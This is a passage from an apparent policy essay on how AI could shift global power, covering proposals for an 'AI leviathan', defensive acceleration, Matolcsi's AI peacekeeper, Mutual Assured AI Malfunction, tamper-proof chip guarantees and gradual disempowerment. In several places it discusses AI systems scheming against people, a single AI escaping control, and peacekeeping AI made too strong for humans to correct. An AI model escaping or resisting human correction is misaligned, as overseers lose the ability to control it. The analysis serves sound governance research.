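| Errors can be corrected | Poor | Depends on the voting rules | Good | Good |

Convergence Analysis recounts that people proposed similar end states for nuclear weapons. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to make every country disarm unless it joined a close American alliance. He expected any wars needed to enforce this to be brief, but Albert Einstein thought that defeating the Soviet Union would require a ruinous ground invasion, after which the United States would have to police the country for generations.

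Aschenbrenner's version for AI is less violent. Once it is clear that the United States will win the race, it would promise China and other rivals not to interfere in their affairs and to share AI's benefits if they accept limits on dangerous AI. The commitment problem fully applies here, because China's last chance to attack comes when American victory becomes clear, and afterwards nobody could make the United States keep its promise. Amadori and colleagues add that it isn't clear the winner would stay stable internally.

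Einstein preferred a world government, as did Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb. The AI counterpart is a coalition whose shared force no member could resist. Convergence Analysis calls an AI system or AI-assisted agency that fills this role an "AI leviathan", and notes that either the winner of a race or a voluntary group of countries could create one. A big advantage of the voluntary route is that members can agree on the rules before any of them is able to dictate terms. But Convergence Analysis accepts that the plan doesn't settle who would build the system or how it would represent everybody's interests. The writer Samuel Hammond wants such a system to stay under human control, which would make mistakes easier to correct, but malicious people could try to seize that control.

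A balance among several powers avoids dependence on any single one. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *distributed vs centralized agents* that, in general, centralised agents are more efficient, while distributed ones are more robust when something unexpected happens. Whether this favours many powers depends on the balance between attack and defence. If ten powers each rely on an AI system with a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is 65%. If one misaligned system is enough to ruin the world, having ten powers is much worse than having a single power with a 10% risk. If the aligned systems can contain the misaligned ones as long as they are in the majority, the risk falls to about 0.2%. These figures assume that the failures are independent, which they may not be if everyone uses similar training methods.

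Rival powers in balance also have to keep any one of them from pulling ahead. One way is to threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A reader of Convergence Analysis's essay doubted that peace among rivals would survive more than a few years of rapid progress. That doubt seems right if the powers keep racing, but less so if they have agreed to slow down.

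### Defensive acceleration

Some people want to make the world stable by making attacks fail, rather than by deciding who should hold power. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defence as much as possible and discouraging those that favour attack. For example, AI could help find and fix flaws in software or detect new diseases early. The idea builds on Nick Bostrom's older proposal to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protection comes before the danger. If defensive acceleration worked, countries and individuals could keep powerful AI without trusting one another much, and no world authority would be needed.

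Barnett and Scher object that defence would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and that some weapons are much easier to build than to stop. Their main example is biological weapons. An attacker needs to release only one pathogen that spreads, whereas defenders may have to detect it, develop a vaccine and protect billions of people. Deterrence can't make up for weak defences, because suicide terrorists have little to fear from retaliation.

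This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone, but a weaker one to defensive acceleration as part of a larger plan. Barnett and Scher suggest strengthening defensive acceleration with controls on the supply of dangerous materials, such as monitoring companies that make DNA to order. They also consider surveillance by AI monitors that wipe their memories afterwards. Such controls would reduce the number of people able to attack, which may be easier than stopping 99% of attacks, but they would require much more government involvement than the original idea. Convergence Analysis adds that companies seeking profit have little reason to build defences first, and that it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence. It suggests that the approach may work better alongside another measure, such as a moratorium.

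### Matolcsi's case for stopping at unipolarity

David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that one country, a coalition or a misaligned AI will probably gain something like a worldwide monopoly on violence within our lifetimes. He calls this military unipolarity. In the versions he hopes for, countries would keep their sovereignty except over military matters and building more powerful AI.

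Matolcsi argues mainly by elimination. If unipolarity never arrives, hostile powers must keep pointing weapons at each other while they build ever more capable AI and spread into space. Stability would require that, throughout this time, either no power gains a large enough lead to disarm the others, or every power that gains one declines to use it. He doesn't rule this out but finds it unlikely.

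Matolcsi tests the idea against a set of plans for AI from the AI Futures Project. Two involve a race between the United States and China, and the project's scenarios for both end in war. If one side wins decisively, it can disarm the other. In the cooperative plan, the two countries slow down together and eventually hand power to AI systems they trust. Matolcsi asks what would then happen to the nine nuclear powers' arsenals, and to small countries that could use new science to build terrible weapons. He once asked a prominent AI safety researcher how superintelligence would protect people from biological attack. The researcher first suggested comfortable bunkers, then tiny robots injected into everyone. Matolcsi expects voters to prefer stopping other countries from building the weapons than to rely on such defenses, so he thinks even the cooperative plan leads to a coalition with overriding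 force. Under an enforced halt to all AI development, reaching that point might take much longer, or countries might become so friendly that war between them is unthinkable.

He would have the coalition offer every country fair terms before using force. Nuclear powers would give up their arsenals in return for guaranteed sovereignty and perhaps a larger share of AI's benefits. If a nuclear power refused, AI-designed weapons, perhaps drones the size of bees, would disable its missiles. AI systems would then watch for new weapons and secret AI projects. These systems would have to be strong enough that no member could expel them, since otherwise the deal would last only as long as every member wanted it to.

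Matolcsi accepts that handing over this much force would require a great deal of trust, but he thinks the job is narrow. The AI must keep the peace and prevent anyone from building smarter AI until some agreed condition is met, such as all the major powers consenting to change the rules. A large number of roughly human-level systems might be enough. He compares this to making a billion copies of a trustworthy person and asking them to enforce a few simple rules. He thinks developers with a few years to experiment could plausibly build AI that deserves similar trust, without any fundamental breakthrough.

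Building superintelligence safely would require much more. The first AI systems would have to design successors that are as well aligned as they are, which would design their own successors, and so on to the limits of intelligence. These systems might start to think in concepts that humans can't understand, and might become so persuasive that it no longer makes sense to talk about them giving impartial advice or humans correcting them. An AI could therefore be good enough to guard a treaty but still be a bad choice to design superintelligence.

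Matolcsi questions why anyone should advance AI further under unipolarity, when there is no rival who might otherwise get there first, which is the usual reason for continuing. He suggests waiting about 100 years before the next increase in AI capability, and would prefer an earlier pause if countries could agree on one. He expects the people in charge to be strongly tempted to continue, because they will have just succeeded with powerful AI and their AI advisers may share their enthusiasm.

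### How much safer is the peacekeeper?

One reader agreed that AI should reach the level of top human experts and then stop for a while, but thought five years could be enough to establish that the AI wasn't scheming against people. The reader added that the remaining problems, such as AI that thinks in alien concepts, might not get easier with a longer wait. Matolcsi replied that five to ten years is only about two election cycles, too short for ordinary people to understand and consent to what comes next. He would rather let a new generation grow up in a richer and safer world. Later generations might become wiser through genetic engineering or by merging with machines, and could decide for themselves whether to build superintelligence.

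A calculation supports the distinction between the two jobs but also shows a weakness in the plan. Suppose each generation of AI has a 95% chance of being well aligned, given that the one before it was. A chain of ten generations then succeeds about 60% of the time, while a peacekeeper that needs only one generation succeeds 95% of the time. But the peacekeeper also has to stay reliable for a century. If it has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, its overall chance of success is about 58%, no better than the chain's. If the yearly chance of failure is 0.05%, its overall chance of success is about 90%.

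Matolcsi's proposal therefore requires AI systems that are well aligned at the start and very rarely fail afterward. He thinks it would be surprising if AI systems were wise enough to guide an intelligence explosion but too unwise to notice and stop their own drift. That is a good reply to someone who would let the same systems control the explosion, but it gives no reason to expect the drift to be small. A failure could also be hard to repair, because he wants the peacekeepers to be too strong for humans to fight. Being able to replace them one part at a time, with several independent groups checking each other, would help more than making them more trustworthy on average. Matolcsi mentions checks and balances, but the plan needs them more than he suggests when he emphasizes how narrow the peacekeepers' job is.

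### Is unipolarity where the world is heading?

Ngo has suggested that unipolarity may seem natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. Recent forecasts are at least consistent with this. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most plausible scenarios in which AI arrives soon lean towards centralisation, either because governments take over AI companies or because a single AI escapes control. Scenarios with one decisive actor are simpler to write than scenarios with many, but that doesn't make them more probable.

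History gives some support to each side. A commenter pointed out that sovereign states have coexisted for centuries without one absorbing the rest. Matolcsi answered that the territory of the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648 and contains about seven today, almost all of them in the European Union and NATO. But that consolidation took more than three centuries and still didn't produce a single state. Worldwide, the number of states has recently grown, and United Nations membership has risen from 51 in 1945 to 193. The German example shows that small states can merge or make peace within a larger rivalry, but it is weak evidence that the largest rivals will do the same.

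Russell's later forecast is a more direct warning. In an essay that UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950, he predicted that before the century ended, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons. He too argued by elimination, but the balance he had dismissed still held in 2000.

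Matolcsi thinks Russell was overconfident but not foolish, and would himself have put the chance of nuclear war or an effective world government by 2000 at about 50%. In his view, Russell expected military technology to keep changing quickly, but nobody ever built a reliable defence against nuclear missiles. Leaders on both sides also came to accept that they couldn't win a nuclear war. AI could make military technology change quickly again and prove Russell right.

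Critics of this explanation note that Russell expected a war as soon as the Soviet Union had enough bombs, even without further inventions. They also credit coordination that he failed to foresee, such as the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, which states might manage again. However, the nuclear balance survived after the United States left that treaty in 2002, so the technical difficulty of stopping missiles probably mattered at least as much.

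A 50% chance of disaster or world government over 50 years corresponds to about 1.4% a year, and a 90% chance to about 4.5%. Neither had happened by 2000. That outcome is five times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one, so it counts strongly against Russell's near-certainty. But this doesn't prove that the nuclear balance was safe, because a world with a 1% yearly risk would also get through 50 years about 60% of the time. Unipolarity therefore looks like one serious possibility among several, and its likelihood depends mostly on whether AI lets a leader defeat a nuclear power without suffering retaliation.

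### Stagnation and tyranny

A monopoly on force could last long after the reasons for it are gone. One reader feared permanent stagnation if the dominant party cared more about keeping power than about improving the world, and thought this likely if today's political leaders or heads of AI companies were in charge. The reader would rather trust a thoughtful AI to govern. Aligning an AI to govern is harder than aligning one to keep the peace, but the fear of stagnation is reasonable.

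Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines a smaller version of the problem, whether Western countries should combine their projects to build artificial general intelligence. Forethought disputes that centralisation is inevitable. It tentatively concludes, with great uncertainty, that combining the projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. If merging a few Western projects is risky for this reason, a monopoly over the whole world's armed forces is presumably riskier.

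Matolcsi would protect people in every country by giving them a right to leave and having new cities ready to receive them. To prevent stagnation, he would schedule the next increase in AI capability after 100 years and the first ship to settle other star systems after 200, unless 80% of the population voted against going ahead. He considers rushing to superintelligence more dangerous than waiting too long. This is plausible on the yearly-risk calculation if the waiting world is very safe and its people can still change course.

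Dates and exit rights only help if someone can enforce them against the dominant party. A victorious government could cancel the vote in year 99 and order its AI systems to ignore the result. A coalition could instead build those systems to refuse such an order from any single member, but it would have to agree on this before one member was strong enough to block it. Requiring unanimous consent to change the rules would protect the members from one another, but would also let a single dictatorship that liked the existing rules block change forever. Majority voting would avoid that, but would let most of the members use force that the rest could not resist.

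## Can rival states hold each other in check?

A coalition with overriding force would need governments to trust one another far more than they do now. Without such a coalition, a state that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI can threaten to wreck the rival's project, or it can seek assurances that the rival won't use its lead to crush others.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a strategy based on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals have reason to act because the builders could lose control of their system, which would endanger everyone,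 or keep control and gain the power to dominate them.

### From spying to open conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

1. spying on AI developers
2. covert interference that sets a project back
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

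A state would start with the mildest measures and escalate only if its rival carried on, so the rival would have several chances to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They also claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Large data centres are easy to find, and no current defence can protect them from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to spies and hackers. On this view, states only have to recognise how exposed they are, without signing anything.

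The claim that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default is only partly right. States can probably interfere with one another's projects, but a threat deters only those who know about it and believe it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why, if MAIM is the default, states have not already gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Mazarr notes that American officials expect to stay ahead and that most Chinese experts don't see a decisive moment coming. If so, MAIM is a better description of what the two countries could do than of what they are doing.

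Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would need careful management. They want each state to tell its rivals in advance how it would escalate, so that they don't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defence kept both superpowers vulnerable. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, because an AI could read secret code on site and report only whether the code complied, whereas a human inspector would remember it.

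In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the plan, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that MAIM should hold for "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

### A different kind of deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return, but the two work quite differently.

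| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project, with worse to follow if it continues |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards dominance |
| How visible the trigger is | Nearly impossible to miss | Partly hidden and open to dispute |
| Whether retaliation survives a first strike | Yes, because some forces, such as submarines, would escape | The threat doesn't rely on retaliation, but a rival that reaches superintelligence first might block any response |

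Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction (MAD) works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Mazarr adds that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of MAD, since nuclear peace relied on neither side being able to strike first without retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is a policy of pre-emption. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. For example, a saboteur can stop a project even if the victim never learns who did it.

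That is a fair reply, but the difference still matters when a government is unsure what its rival is doing. A nuclear power can wait for better information because it could still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may be unable to respond, so uncertainty gives it a reason to act early.

### Can anyone see the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI objects that this is about the last moment when anyone could respond, and that the step from there to a decisive advantage might be very short. A state could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. AI that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too, and developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do. The acceleration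 METR measured at Anthropic, well short of full automation, is the kind of gradual approach MIRI has in mind.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. States could start with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks.

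Vagueness can work, but the example is an easier case than AI. A country knows when its power grid has failed, whereas a state practising MAIM has to attack before any harm occurs, based on evidence of what a foreign laboratory might soon achieve.

That evidence could easily mislead. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival secretly crosses the line. Intelligence agencies notice 90% of crossings but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In any year, the chance of a correct alarm is 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so about two in three alarms are false. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 63%.

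AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies this difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but false alarms do more damage when governments have prepared attacks and promised to use them. MAIM therefore makes the world safer only if the accompanying inspections and talks prevent more false alarms than the readiness to attack turns deadly.

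Those inspections would be hard to get. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to demand them under threat of sabotage. But as MIRI points out, a state can't threaten to punish a violation that it needs the inspections to detect. It could threaten something else its rival values, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would resist. States would do better to agree on openness early, before either has much to hide. Barnett and Scher, for instance, suggest banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

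### Does sabotage stop a project or only slow it?

Developers can recover from many kinds of attack. MIRI notes that they save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Even the Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analysis draws on, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress, only more slowly. MIRI admits that these games are a small sample.

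If a project needs 24 months of undisturbed work and an attack destroys three months of progress every six months, the project takes 45 months. If better defences cut the damage to one month per attack, it takes 28. Barnett and Scher fear that attacks will become less effective in this way, since each side may fix its weaknesses until its rival has no methods of attack left.

A threat of delay may not deter a determined state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. Suppose dominance is worth 100 points, an attempt takes away 5, and giving up is worth 0. If rivals wreck 90% of attempts, trying is still worth 0.1 × 100 − 5, or 5 points. Sabotage alone deters the state only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time. If rivals also inflict a punishment of 20 points whenever an attempt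 fails, trying is worth 5 − 0.9 × 20, or −13 points. Punishment therefore makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it also brings both countries closer to war.

If the government sees a 30% chance that its own project's success would end in a catastrophe worth −100, success is worth only 40 points on average, and a 90% chance of sabotage is just enough to deter it. MAIM works best against governments that already think superintelligence is dangerous, which are also the ones most likely to sign an agreement.

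Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is useful even against a rival that won't stop. The rival would have to divert money from research to protecting its project. It would also reveal its intentions if it refused inspections and strengthened its defenses. The supply chain for AI chips is also so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. These points show that MAIM could delay a rival's project, but the word "assured" implies that it would reliably stop one.

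### The danger of war, and of cheaper AI

Mazarr doubts that either government would carry out the threat. He thinks neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also fears that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack each other anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder gives them less drastic steps to take first. They also say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leader.

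Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a scenario they call "Threat of Sabotage", the same as for an American race for dominance. They rate the risk of misuse as low, and the risks of loss of control and bad lock-in as medium. They judge the arrangement stable only while each side's projects are visible and vulnerable to the other. AI companies would therefore have to protect their models from terrorists while leaving a rival superpower able to monitor and interfere with them.

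Both conditions are easiest to meet while frontier AI needs huge data centres. There would be few warning signs and no obvious target if developers could make a dangerous system by giving an existing model a little more training, or if they spread the work over many small sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help once development needs less computing power, but inspectors can only check places they know about.

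States could make a breakout take longer by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher add that states might also have to delete AI systems that can automate research, and that it would be hard to verify that every copy was gone. MIRI would move the red line back to making advanced chips or amassing them, which outsiders can see more easily, though it accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. With these changes, MAIM would look much like a halt backed by force.

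Even a perfectly stable standoff would leave the alignment problem unsolved. Barnett and Scher imagine that the United States and China convincingly give up trying to dominate each other but still rush to superintelligence because it is profitable.

### A balance without threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its society better able to withstand cyberattacks, pandemics and AI accidents. A secure ability to retaliate would deter attacks, as it did in the Cold War.

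Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would put one country at another's mercy. If he is right, his proposal is much safer than MAIM, but it could make things worse if progress is sudden. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, which would protect it against a first strike but would also make a secret project harder to find or stop.

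Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the harder case, in which one country may gain a decisive advantage. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use such power to "trample" other countries, that is, to threaten their survival. This is the commitment problem again, but they point out that a rival needs only enough reassurance to make war the worse option.

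Suppose a preventive war would be 10% as bad for a rival as being trampled. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then trample others. Together these make a 12.5% chance of being trampled, which is above 10%, so the rival prefers war. If American reassurance lowers the chance that the United States would use its advantage to trample others to 35%, the combined chance falls to 8.75% and the rival prefers peace. But if the rival is already certain that AI can give a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it first, reassurance has to lower that chance below 10%.

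### Why it is hard to look harmless

A state can try to prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice. Patell and Guest show that an up-front sacrifice is useless here. Suppose dominance is worth 100 points to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 20 points in a preventive war. The restrained state would give up as much as 20 points to reassure its rival and avoid the war. The aggressive state would give up as much as 120, because it would also gain dominance. It will match any sacrifice the restrained state is willing to make, so the rival can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of state it faces.

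A penalty for breaking a promise works better. If a state would lose at least 100 points by trampling others, even an aggressive state has no reason to do it. But such a large penalty is hard to find. A country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation, and a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial after an AI-driven boom. The country's intentions might also change, for example under a new president.

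One possible penalty for attacking a rival is the loss of AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive superpower might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike two targets at once. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

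More ordinary measures could start sooner. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their systems to behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more say over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. Patell and Guest think each measure is weak alone but that several together might be enough. Some could backfire, because a rival may take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming.

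The strongest assurance would make it impossible for one state to trample another. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which are weapons that can fire only at an aggressor, and systems that would automatically lock a country's key assets if it struck first. Both depend on sensors that neither side can fool, and each side would have a strong motive to try. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself outside a set area, would be easier to trust. If the assurance relied on AI refusing to help design offensive weapons, the AI's successors and anything that helped build them would have to refuse too.

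### Chips that enforce the rules

A state's promise is more convincing to its rivals if its AI chips enforce it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The design would be public so that every country could examine it.

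In the milder version, the second processor only produces evidence. It could confirm, for example, that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. In the stronger version, it blocks training jobs that break the rules. The chips would need an update every few months to keep working, and they would accept new rules only if an agreed group of states had signed them. No member could then suddenly leave the agreement, though a country able to make its own chips could gradually replace the restricted ones.

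A leading country could also use the same chips to share access to AI. It could send a model to sealed chips abroad, where other countries could use it privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Those countries could keep using the model even if relations soured.

Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when such an agreement would hold. It holds if a state that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race before the others respond, if uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning is at most about one and a half times as good as keeping the balance. A rough check gives a similar answer. If a kept agreement is worth 1 and either defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, cheating at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1, so a state gains almost nothing by it. With the same 75% chance of winning, a government that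 put the risk at 2% and thought victory three times as good as the balance would get 2.2 from cheating. It would comply only if early detection kept its chance of winning below about 34%.

The scheme also has technical limits. Petrie and colleagues think a very secure version could take several years to develop. It would cover only the most compute-intensive AI, and a chip can't detect whether its owner is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Inspectors would also need to monitor factories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if only ten were, the chance would fall to 1%. Testing is therefore more likely to expose a secret training run,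 which would need many compromised devices, than the theft of a model, which might need only one.

### Balance of power or sovereignty?

States would also have to decide what the chips should be used to guarantee. One of the two aims Aarne and Petrie distinguish is a balance-of-power guarantee, which keeps any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the size of training runs or the total amount of compute in use, share the best models, or develop frontier AI only in a joint project. They could also give each bloc a veto over the others' most advanced work, or over all their use of AI chips. Aarne and Petrie see the veto as similar to MAIM but less volatile. Lagging states would mostly use it as leverage to make the leader slow down or share.

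A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader get ahead but forbids it to threaten other states. The leader might promise not to develop technology that would defeat their nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. The first promise would be very hard to verify for long. Nobody knows in advance which discoveries could make a deterrent useless, so inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system.

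The leading state would much prefer to guarantee weaker states' sovereignty, since it could then keep most of what it gains from AI. Weaker states have good reason to want a balance of power instead. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI lets one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 5%. After ten years, the first is about eight and a half times as large. Even if it has kept every promise so far, the other country now has little means of holding it to them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to push for a balance of power early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

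A sovereignty guarantee is easier for the leader to accept but harder for other states to rely on. It could work temporarily if those states expect to catch up. A permanent guarantee would need some restriction that the leader couldn't remove, however rich it became.

### What middle powers could add

In multi-sovereign deterrence, several states would share the power to stop a dangerous project, so the decision wouldn't rest with two frightened superpowers. Middle powers could not win an AI race, but some of them control things the leaders need, such as Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch machines used in them. Other countries could host chips that a superpower had deposited as a penalty, or be among those that sign updates to the chips' rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest distributing the supply chain so that no bloc could make AI chips alone.

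How well a shared veto works depends heavily on how many states must agree to use it. Suppose five states share a veto. Each has an 80% chance of voting to block a project that is truly dangerous, and a 2% chance each year of voting to block one for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. If any one state can block a project, a dangerous one will almost certainly be stopped, but the chance of a wrongful block is nearly 10% a year. If three of the five must agree, the chance of stopping a dangerous project is still 94%, and the chance of a wrongful block falls below 0.01% a year.

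These figures are based on the five deciding independently, which is optimistic when several of them rely on the same superpower for their defence. The five could also lose influence, because refusing to sell new chips doesn't affect those already in use, and both superpowers have reason to build their own supply chains. Middle powers would therefore gain more from a lasting say in how the chips work than from threatening to cut off supplies. They would probably also want guaranteed access to advanced models in return for helping to police them.

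### Which of these could last?

A lasting balance would have to survive one state moving ahead and dangerous systems becoming cheaper to build, both of which AI is likely to bring about. MAIM is poorly suited to both changes because it gives a leading state a reason to hurry or hide its work, and because rivals would have nothing to target once small sites are enough to build dangerous systems. It slows development mainly through fear, and its designers want to replace it within years. An agreed version such as mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), in which each side can destroy the other's compute if the deal breaks down, would make the threat more reliable but would still need visible targets.

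Pledges of restraint could lower the risk of war, and some would be easy to begin. But they don't limit the leading state's power, so they become less reliable as its lead grows. Mazarr's equilibrium could last if progress is as gradual as he expects.

Shared control over chips has the best chance of creating a lasting balance because it can remove the gains from breaking out, rather than only threatening whoever tries. It would fail if ordinary computers became enough for dangerous AI, and it requires rivals to cooperate before the technology is ready. Fear of sabotage might make them more willing to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason. Expecting rivals to attack any project they can't see into gives a government such a reason, but it also gives it a reason to build in secret. Which reason is stronger may depend on whether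 governments agree on inspections before they learn how to hide their projects.

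## Can power stay divided inside countries when AI does the work?

An agreement to share control over chips could stop the United States and China from dominating each other but still leave a few people in charge of each country. A government could replace its officials and soldiers with AI without breaking the agreement, and it would have a reason to, because a state that automates its economy and army faster than an equally well-equipped rival still pulls ahead. A seizure of power at home would also endanger peace abroad, since new rulers may ignore their predecessors' promises. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that if their country leads in AI, they might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

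### Why rulers have needed people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce things and pay taxes. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, or talk to a journalist. AI could remove this dependence one piece at a time.

Suppose a government raises 100 a year in taxes, 80 from workers and 20 from companies. A general strike that halves workers' incomes costs it 40, and schooling that costs 10 and adds 15 to workers' later taxes pays for itself. If AI firms then replace most workers and come to supply 95 of the 100, the same strike costs the government 2.5 and the same schooling brings in less than 1. A government that cared only about revenue would close the schools and listen far more to the AI firms than to the strikers. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project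 fears that governments would come to see citizens as "just mouths to feed".

AI could replace officials next. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, a ruler could examine every tax return an opponent has ever filed, without relying on clerks who might refuse or alert the press. Replacing soldiers and manual workers requires much better robots, since today's are far from matching people at all physical tasks. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might cut to below $1.

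People could still vote once AI does the work, but an election removes a leader only if the leader then leaves office. Leaders who lost elections have left partly because they couldn't count on officials and soldiers to help them stay.

Countries that live off oil or minerals offer the closest evidence. Their governments often become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes, a pattern known as the resource curse. Norway avoided it and was an established democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth if they come first. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. A state run by AI wouldn't need its citizens even for that, so the problem may be worse with AI than it has been with oil.

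The government in the example now relies on a few companies for nearly all its income, so it still isn't independent. Either the owners of those companies gain power over the government, or the government takes control of the companies.

### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence through ordinary competition, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plots a coup. In their account, companies replace workers, and later managers, because AI is cheaper and better. AI produces a growing share of culture, some of which may exploit human weaknesses. States funded by AI profits have little reason to represent their citizens, and they gain new ways to influence what citizens think, which makes resistance harder to organise.

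Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the institutions using those systems would no longer need people. They think this could end in human extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live well and might lose the means to claim them. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Small differences in speed are enough to start the process. Imagine two groups of companies, equal in size. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 30% a year, while the other makes AI wait for human approval and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the second group's share of the total has fallen from 50% to 17%. A law requiring human approval would protect the second group at home, but foreign companies not bound by such a law would have the advantage.

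Sceptics reply that powerful people want to stay powerful. Shareholders can let AI run a company and still decide who gets the profits. If they have trustworthy AI advisers, they can ask whether a proposed change would take away their control, and vote against it if it would. The fast-growing companies in the example may still belong to people, who have become very rich. Defenders of the theory answer that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their organisations as much as they direct them, and that a leader who insists on keeping humans in charge will lose to one who doesn't.

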